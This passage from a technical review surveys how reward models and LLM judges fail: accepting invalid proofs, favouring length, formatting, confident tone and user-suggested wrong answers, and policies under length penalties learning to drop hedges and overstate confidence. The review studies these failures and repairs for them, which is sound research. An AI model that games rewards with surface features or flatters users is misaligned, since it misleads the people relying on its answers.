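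| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected, with a sound explanation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Several of these models approve almost any plausible proof. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems, but it caught no more invalid proofs than gpt-oss-120b, which was the worst at writing them. The models would presumably judge ordinary proofs more accurately, because the team selected proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts.

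For the last column, another model compared each judge's explanation with the experts' notes. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected an invalid proof, its explanation of the flaw failed this check.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Something similar happens when judges compare two responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took 1,000 comparisons for which human annotators had explained their choices, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into between three and seven separate reasons. A judge then had to list five reasons of its own and pick a winner. Another language model paired up the two lists, using each reason at most once, and scored every match from 0 to 1. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is

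$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $S_k$ is the total match score for comparison $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of human reasons.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the reasons people gave. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the better response about as often as the larger o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted short adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the right response. o3 counted the characters and found that the other response had left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the chosen response's emoji and clear labels, and matched none of the four human reasons.

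The measure gives no credit for a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the other 60% of reasons were bad. This makes the measure more useful for comparing models than as an absolute grade.

Rationale consistency is also useful for tracking a single model through training. When the team rewarded a judge only for picking the right winner, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A verdict has only a few possible values, so a judge can often get the reward by guessing from superficial features, and careful checking may not add enough reward for training to preserve it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found the same weakness in a small Qwen judge. Reviewers classed 30–75% of its correct rejections as lucky,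 depending on the format.

Wang, Liu and colleagues propose fixing this by multiplying the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so that neither earns a reward alone. This raised rationale consistency to 0.37. A judge with 30 billion parameters trained this way reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover, rationale consistency was 0.25, barely above the untrained model's 0.24. The method also needs human explanations, which most preference datasets lack.

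### Scoring a solution without its question

Scalar reward models give no reasons for their scores, so researchers have to infer what affects a score by changing the input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four maths reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than cutting steps from the solution. Putting random numbers into the question changed them much more, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

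The team then used the altered inputs for best-of-N sampling. The table gives the average accuracy over four maths tests.

| What the reward model read | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 (%) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no selection) | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 66.5 |
| Full solution only | 32.2 | 66.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2 | 65.5 |
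| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6 | 64.6 |
| Someone else's question and full solution | 24.0 | 65.4 |

The Llama results are more informative, because selection improved Qwen by only 2.1 points and differences of a few tenths could easily be noise. For Llama, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. Removing the question therefore cut the gain by 29%, though Xu and colleagues call the loss minor.

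I don't think the paper's title follows from this.

Written solutions tend to restate the numbers and the goal, so removing the question still leaves much of its information in the solution. A mismatched question wiped out the entire gain for Llama, so the reward model must use the question to some extent. But the results show that a reward model can rank solutions mostly by their internal coherence. A tidy solution to a misread problem might therefore score well, though the experiment didn't isolate that case. Some of the score changes may also reflect how unfamiliar the altered inputs were.

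### When checking is easier than solving

These failures cast some doubt on a common argument for model-based scoring, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The argument holds for finding the prime factors of a huge number, which is hard to do but easy to check by multiplying the factors together, because the answer itself contains what the checker needs. An answer of 1/3 to the problem about the bags gives a judge nothing to check it with, so the judge has to redo the work or examine every step.

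In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this computational advantage from a factual one, which resembles being able to recognise a name more easily than recall it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to recognise it more slowly than the ability to produce it. But a model can recognise a fact only if the training text covers it enough. Results for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fit this pattern. On obscure facts, then, a judge may have no advantage over the model it is judging.

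When the team rewrote the training text to give a new answer, models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A judge trained on both the story about flowing glass and its correction could likewise approve both answers to the window-pane question.

For small models, judging may even be the harder task. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on parts of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. Asked to judge responses, the models averaged 20.0% on Factuality and 21.2% on Math with the best prompting method for each. The researchers then had the models guess the prompt from each response, and scored the response by how many words the guess shared with the real prompt. That raised the averages to 27.9% and 27.2%, barely above chance, so the method avoids bad judgements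 without detecting many errors. It worked far better at spotting off-topic responses.

### Reasoning before scoring

Reward models that reason before scoring do better on maths. In the comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a scalar Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 59.2% on the maths part of RM-Bench, while RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons first, scored 91.8%. On the whole benchmark, they scored 70.5% and 83.9%. But the newer and smaller Skywork model in the previous section scored 82.6% on RM-Bench without writing anything, so better data and starting models evidently matter a lot too.

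Longer reasoning doesn't solve the basic problem either. When Zhou and colleagues used the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as judges, the judges caught more errors on easier problems. But they still rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, and missed more of the errors that strong solvers made.

### Combining weak scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, a combination of them can be more accurate than any one of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and LLM judges. Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the least informative scorers and gives more weight to the accurate ones.

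The clever part is estimating accuracy with hardly any labelled answers. In a simplified version, scorer $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the answer is correct or not, and the scorers err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three scorers give three such equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. If the agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the accuracies must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, provided all three beat chance. Weaver estimates each scorer's accuracy separately for correct and wrong answers, and fits all pairs of scorers at once.

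The team had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and compared ways of choosing one. GPQA Diamond, in the middle column, consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model from RewardBench | 49.7 | 72.7 |
| Equal-weight average of ten reward models | 41.3 | 69.1 |
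| Weaver | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver got 82% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring, while an equal-weight average got almost none. Running every answer through dozens of models takes a lot of compute, but a distilled scorer with 400 million parameters kept nearly all of the accuracy. Weaver still had trouble finding correct answers to the hardest questions, such as the maths problems in AIMO 2024, for which few of the 100 answers were right. The team also tried fitting a separate version for each level of difficulty, defined by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but a developer wouldn't know that ratio for new questions.

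The method's weak point is its reliance on judges making independent errors, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, that means an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports what seems a more encouraging result, an average overlap of only 16–21% between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. But some overlap would occur by chance. If two judges each failed on a random quarter of the items, both would have failed on about 14% of the items that either got wrong.

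A judge is also less useful when it is similar to the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain little from checking their own answers and often gain more from a judge in a different family. Stronger models were better at checking other families but worse at checking themselves. In the matching model above, a judge similar to the solver has a high $m$, because both tend to arrive at the same wrong answer. This is a reason to be cautious about DeepSeek's decision to let the policy grade its own responses.

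### Reference answers and tools

A judge that has a reference answer can compare a response with it instead of solving the problem. Kong and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, working alone, rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. When it had the experts' annotations and only had to grade other judges' verdicts against them, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. These figures don't directly measure the benefit of a reference, because grading a verdict is a different task from checking a proof. Someone also has to produce the reference first, which is hardest for the questions that judges get wrong.

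Tools can replace some of that expert work. A formal proof checker such as Lean can determine whether a proof is valid once someone has translated it into the checker's language. For tasks without such a checker, a model can write a program to check solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on this. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions to agent tasks but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. They did worst when they had to inspect the state an agent had left behind, accepting 27.7% of valid solutions on average. Presumably many of the programs checked for one way of completing the task and rejected any other.

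## How style, length and confidence sway the score

When a reward model can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, presentation often decides the ranking. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model that did worse than guessing on RM-Bench when the wrong response had the more appealing style.

### How a surface feature earns weight

Anything that helps predict the label lowers the training loss, even if it has no bearing on correctness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which many open reward models use. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. Labellers may like lists, or better answers may tend to contain them, but the Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases. If nothing else about a pair helps predict the label, the best-fitting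 score gap is log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 in favour of the list.

A gap of that size is harmless as long as the evidence of correctness is strong. If an obvious error lowers a response's score by 3 points, formatting can't make up the difference. But on a hard question, where a subtle error might lower the score by only 0.3 points, the wrong answer with the list scores 0.34 higher than the correct one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 30.

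*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two responses to a prompt about why leaves change colour in autumn. One has bold text and several paragraphs, but it invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. FsfairX, a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the true one at −3.0468. The gap is small, but best-of-N sampling would still keep the false answer, and a DPO dataset would record it as chosen.

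### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers usually differ from short ones in content, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence that length itself affects the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness, or sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. GPT-4o then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and an original, cancels out most of the other changes that rewriting introduces. The study used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

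The test covered four reward models trained on Skywork data and three LLM judges. The structured version ranked higher in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose version in 60.1%. Across the five features, the reward models' rankings conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

The 89.5% preference for structure is the most striking result but also the least worrying, because people chose the structured version about as often. The reward models disagreed with people least often on structure, about 15% of the time. On vagueness and jargon they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The LLM judges favoured the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

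Imbalances in the training data plausibly explain part of these preferences. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of just 0.18. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data, but the test design may account for part of the effect. When two responses differ in only one feature, even a tiny weight on that feature decides the ranking, so a high preference rate shows that the weight is consistently positive but gives little information about its size.

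### Padding, hedging and agreeing

Using questions with known answers makes it possible to test reward models without treating human taste as the standard. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model, built on DeBERTa and released in 2023, and four recent ones, including the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution and a wrong one for each of a set of school maths problems, both typically under 200 words. It then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each version of the correct solution outscored the wrong one. Its last column is for a repair described later.

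| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Padded correct solution (%) | Padded, after the repair (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa can't tell right from wrong here when the solutions have similar lengths, so its 83.7% comes from length alone. The newer models have the opposite fault. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and padding now costs them between 7.5 and 25 points of accuracy. (A small model did the padding, and any mistakes it added would explain part of the drop.)

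Expressions of doubt matter even more. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for added uncertainty. A sensible scorer that can do the task should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

Hedging should slightly lower a correct answer's score and raise a wrong one's. On four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice maths, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly 0.7% of the time. A language model trained on such scores gets a higher reward for dropping the hedge whether or not its answer is right, which may be one cause of hallucination.

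The user's opinion also affects the score. The team kept only questions that a reward model ranked correctly, then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favoured that answer between 24% (the larger Qwen-based Skywork model) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. Ai2's model did so 58% of the time, despite strong results on ordinary benchmarks.

The order of the options in a question can also affect a reward model's accuracy. When the prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on school maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the order made no difference. The newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, while DeBERTa did better when it came last.

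Fein and colleagues also report a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. They measured how probable a response is under model $m$, compared with a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y\mid x),$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. Across 4,800 responses, the average size of the correlation between this quantity and the reward was about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

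All five reward models, including DeBERTa, which has no connection to Qwen, gave higher scores to text that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned a relatively high probability. The team interprets these correlations as rewards for a familiar style, but they may instead arise because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns more probability to good answers. Rewriting the same content in different models' styles would separate the two explanations.

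### What the base model contributes

Reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on, before any training on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same data, but the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

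Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favored words about communion, such as "friends". The underlying pretrained models showed the same split in the probabilities they assign to these words.

To see whether preference data would erase the gap, the team trained pairs of reward models from the two bases with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the gap. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both others after that much training.

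None of these rankings is an error, since the question has no right answer. Presumably few preference pairs compare love with freedom, so training leaves the base model's associations largely uncorrected. It may also leave the base model's associations with some surface features uncorrected. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models that share a training recipe but have different base models, and option order changed their school-maths accuracy by 4, 8 and 24 points.

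### Scores from a DPO-trained model

DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy it trains can act as one, because the quantity $s_\theta(x,y)$ in the DPO loss is a score that can be used to rank responses. Such implicit reward models tend to be less accurate than explicit ones trained on the same pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace this to implicit models relying more heavily on the exact words of a response.

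An explicit reward model computes its score as $w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the language model's internal state after it has read the prompt and response, and $w$ is a learned list of weights called the reward head. Suppose training updates only $w$. One step on a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by an amount proportional to

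$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big).$$

The wording of $\bar y$ affects the score only through the internal state $h$. Paraphrases tend to have similar internal states, so raising the score of a chosen response also raises the scores of its paraphrases.

An implicit reward model scores a response by its log-probability. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word of a reply takes probability away from other likely first words, such as "Absolutely". Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase, even though the two mean the same thing.

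Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

The differences are smaller on realistic data, and they aren't all in the same direction. The table shows averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained all the parameters in these runs, so the results don't depend on the assumption that only $w$ changes.

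| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | New pairs from the same chat data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New pairs from the same maths data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

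The implicit models' 10-point lead on maths and code after chat training remains unexplained. The lead also means the weakness is specific to changes of wording rather than a general lack of ability.

Razin and colleagues ruled out one popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model can recognise good answers only if it learns to write them. They trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks but could not produce a single correct route.

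### Removing a direction

Many repairs work on the internal state $h$ of an explicit reward model. If one direction in $h$ tracks length, a developer can delete that part before the model computes the score. Fein and colleagues find the direction from examples that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as padded and concise versions of the same solutions. They average $h$ over each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

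$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} \rVert}.$$

Then they subtract the component of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component completely. Because the score is $w \cdot h$, the edit lowers it by $\alpha\,(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$, where $p\cdot h$ is the strength of the feature in this response and $w\cdot p$ is the weight the reward head gives it.

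The last column of the maths table shows the effect. Padding now lowers the newer models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points instead of 7.5 to 25, and their accuracy on concise solutions barely changes. DeBERTa falls to just below chance, so it had been relying almost entirely on length. For hedging, removing a direction cut the average penalty from 22.6 points to nearly zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1%.

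The edit stops helping if it is too strong. Another test appended a stated confidence of low, medium or high to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred level tracked correctness. For the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at an edit strength of $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For the two Llama-based models, $\alpha = 1$ was already too strong, probably because it removed some real information about correctness.

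The repair helped best-of-N sampling only modestly. When reward models chose among 64 solutions to each school maths problem, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

The method did not reduce sycophancy. Removing the agreement direction made Ai2's model follow wrong suggestions on school maths more often, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%. It also made the model follow correct suggestions less often on problems it had ranked wrongly by itself, 27.6% of the time instead of 96.3%. The model represents agreeing with a user who is right in much the same way as agreeing with one who is wrong, so no single direction separates the two.

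Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave $h$ alone and edit the reward head:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c,$$

where $c$ is a direction that varies with an attribute such as length or confidence. If $c$ is parallel to $p$ and $\lambda = \alpha$, this gives exactly the same scores as the previous method. The new part is how the method chooses its edits. It sets $\lambda$ for each attribute as high as a fixed limit on lost accuracy allows, measured on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the reward and by how much the edit would change the scores, neither of which requires knowing the better responses.

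Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, by 18.0 on a set of Chatbot Arena pairs where style conflicts with the users' choice, and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. It beat two methods that retrain the reward model. However, style favours the wrong response in the pairs that make up the first two test sets, so a correction that simply punished style would also score well on them. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection against this.

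### Counterfactual training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried changing the data instead. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, such as heavy jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

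The loss should produce this result, because the feature appears only in the worse response of each new pair, so the reward model can lower its loss by treating the feature as a sign of a bad answer. That helps if the feature had too much weight before. But the reward models had favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so for these features the training overcorrected. Adding pairs in which the better response has the feature might prevent this by making the feature useless for telling which response is better.

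### Correcting scores at inference time

The method by Shinoda and colleagues also leaves the reward model's parameters unchanged, but it works on individual neurons throughout the network. It uses 500 items from RewardBench to measure how each neuron's activity varies with five style features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, less than 2% of the total, and holds them at their median values whenever the reward model scores a response. In the example about autumn leaves, this puts the true answer ahead by 0.06 points.

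Simpler corrections adjust only for length. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character in the response. Another fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve's value from each reward. The table shows FsfairX's results on RM-Bench, where style favours the right response in the easy part and the wrong one in the hard part.

| Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
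| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Fitted length curve | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Holding neurons at their medians | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The fitted curve mostly replaces one bias with its opposite, but a test on only the hard part would show a 30-point improvement. Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off as their method's main advantage. On this reward model, however, the method avoids the trade-off largely because it changes very little.

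The neuron method did help somewhat when FsfairX labeled pairs for DPO. A Llama model trained on the corrected labels beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 51.2% of the time in AlpacaEval, a chat test with an LLM judge, compared with 49.7% for uncorrected labels and 46.9% for labels corrected with the fixed length penalty. After a statistical adjustment for length, the penalty led with 44.0%, followed by the neuron method at 39.5% and no correction at 37.8%.

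### One correction can feed another bias

Even a repair that works on a benchmark can fail in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. They compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

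As the length penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, dropped from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the training a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the changes.

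Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The reward model already scored hedges and caveats low, and a length penalty also counts against them because they add words, so the policy learns to drop them. This explains the rise in confidence well, but the 15-point loss in accuracy may have a more direct cause. A model that has to keep its answers short has less room to work towards a fact before stating it. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that one led to the other.

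The team also proved that no benchmark made of fixed responses can detect the problem in general. They constructed four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, the correction and the benchmark results are identical, even if the benchmark has access to the true quality of every response. In one case the correction works, and in another it works but strengthens a different bias. In the other two, quality fails to improve or gets worse, with or without a shift to another bias. The benchmark misses these differences because training moves each policy towards different responses, and the benchmark covers none of these movements.

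The fitted length curve shows a milder version of this gap between testing and use. It cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04, measured over a pool of AlpacaEval responses to many prompts. But best-of-N sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average correlation was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction. The correction also lowered the accuracy of the school maths solutions that Ai2's reward model selected, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

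Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, including their own direction-removal method, and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Ruling it out requires training a policy, or at least running best-of-N sampling, and measuring several features of the output along with its quality. Liu and colleagues did part of this in their later work on BiasReducer. They used an edited reward model for both best-of-N and GRPO, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results less verbose and less sycophantic, with similar quality. It did not rate stated confidence, the feature that rose under the length penalty.

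### When length and structure carry quality

A good reply to much of this work is that surface features are often informative. A longer answer may include a condition that the short one leaves out, and a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph for carrying out steps. The losses in AlpacaEval's plain win rate under a length penalty fit this view, though the LLM judge used to compute that rate may also be biased toward longer answers.

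Bharadwaj and colleagues aim for a reward model that scores structured answers higher as often as people prefer them, rather than one that ignores structure. By that standard, the original reward models were already about right, and completely removing a feature's influence would make a reward model worse. A correction for length estimated from whole responses can't easily separate useful content from padding, because both add words.

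For factual questions, however, human preference is a doubtful target. The people in that study chose the response they preferred, and someone who wrongly believes that glass flows would prefer the longer, more fluent account of how this made old window panes thick at the bottom. The maths test by Fein and colleagues uses a stricter standard that still leaves room for useful length. A reward model may score a concise solution above or below a padded one, as long as it scores neither below a wrong answer.

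## One score for a response that mixes true and false sentences

A reward model can rank two responses correctly and still help teach the policy something false. Suppose a response to the window-pane question correctly explains that old glass was uneven from the start, then adds that glass melts at 200 °C. It is still better than the response claiming that glass flows, so it should be chosen. But the label applies to the whole response, so training makes the false sentence about melting more likely along with the rest.

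### How one label reaches every sentence

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If response $y$ consists of sentences $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the score that DPO assigns to it becomes

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_i \mid x, u_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u_i \mid x, u_{<i})}.$$

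One training step on a preference pair then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u^w_i \mid x, u^w_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u^l_j \mid x, u^l_{<j})\Big],$$

where $u^w_i$ are the sentences of the chosen response, $u^l_j$ are those of the rejected one, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes a sentence more likely. The factor in front of the brackets is a single number for the whole pair. DPO therefore pushes every sentence of the chosen response up and every sentence of the rejected one down, whether or not they are true.

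Say the chosen response has 8 true sentences out of 10 and the rejected one has 4 out of 10. The label is right, but DPO pushes up 2 false sentences and pushes down 4 true ones, so 6 of the 20 sentences go the wrong way. More generally, if the two responses are equally long and their shares of true sentences are $t_w$ and $t_l$, the share pushed the wrong way is

$$\frac{(1-t_w) + t_l}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t_w - t_l}{2}.$$

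The share of wrong pushes depends only on the gap between the two responses. It is 30% for a gap of 0.4, as in the example, and 45% for a gap of 0.1. So even when a scorer ranks two similar responses correctly, nearly half of the pushes are wrong.

DPO can still improve factuality because the pushes add up over many pairs. In the example, false sentences get 2 pushes up and 6 down. A false claim that appears mostly in rejected responses will become less likely overall. But a misconception that the policy repeats in nearly every response gets about as many pushes up as down, so it is likely to remain.

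Reinforcement learning with one reward per response has the same problem, since GRPO normally applies a response's advantage over its group to every token. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adds a single factuality label to each response. This can correct a preference pair that ranked the less factual response first, but it can't distinguish the true sentences in a response from the false ones.

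### Masking sentences

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave incorrect sentences in the chosen response and correct sentences in the rejected response out of the loss. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 32 responses to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a language model trained to annotate hallucinations, then labeled every sentence as no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. Sentences without facts counted as correct. For each question, the response with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen one, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected one.

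Write $a_i = 0$ for a correct sentence and $a_i = 1$ for a hallucinated one. The masked sums are

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i = 0} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^w_i \mid x, u^w_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u^w_i \mid x, u^w_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j = 1} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^l_j \mid x, u^l_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u^l_j \mid x, u^l_{<j})},$$

and the loss is

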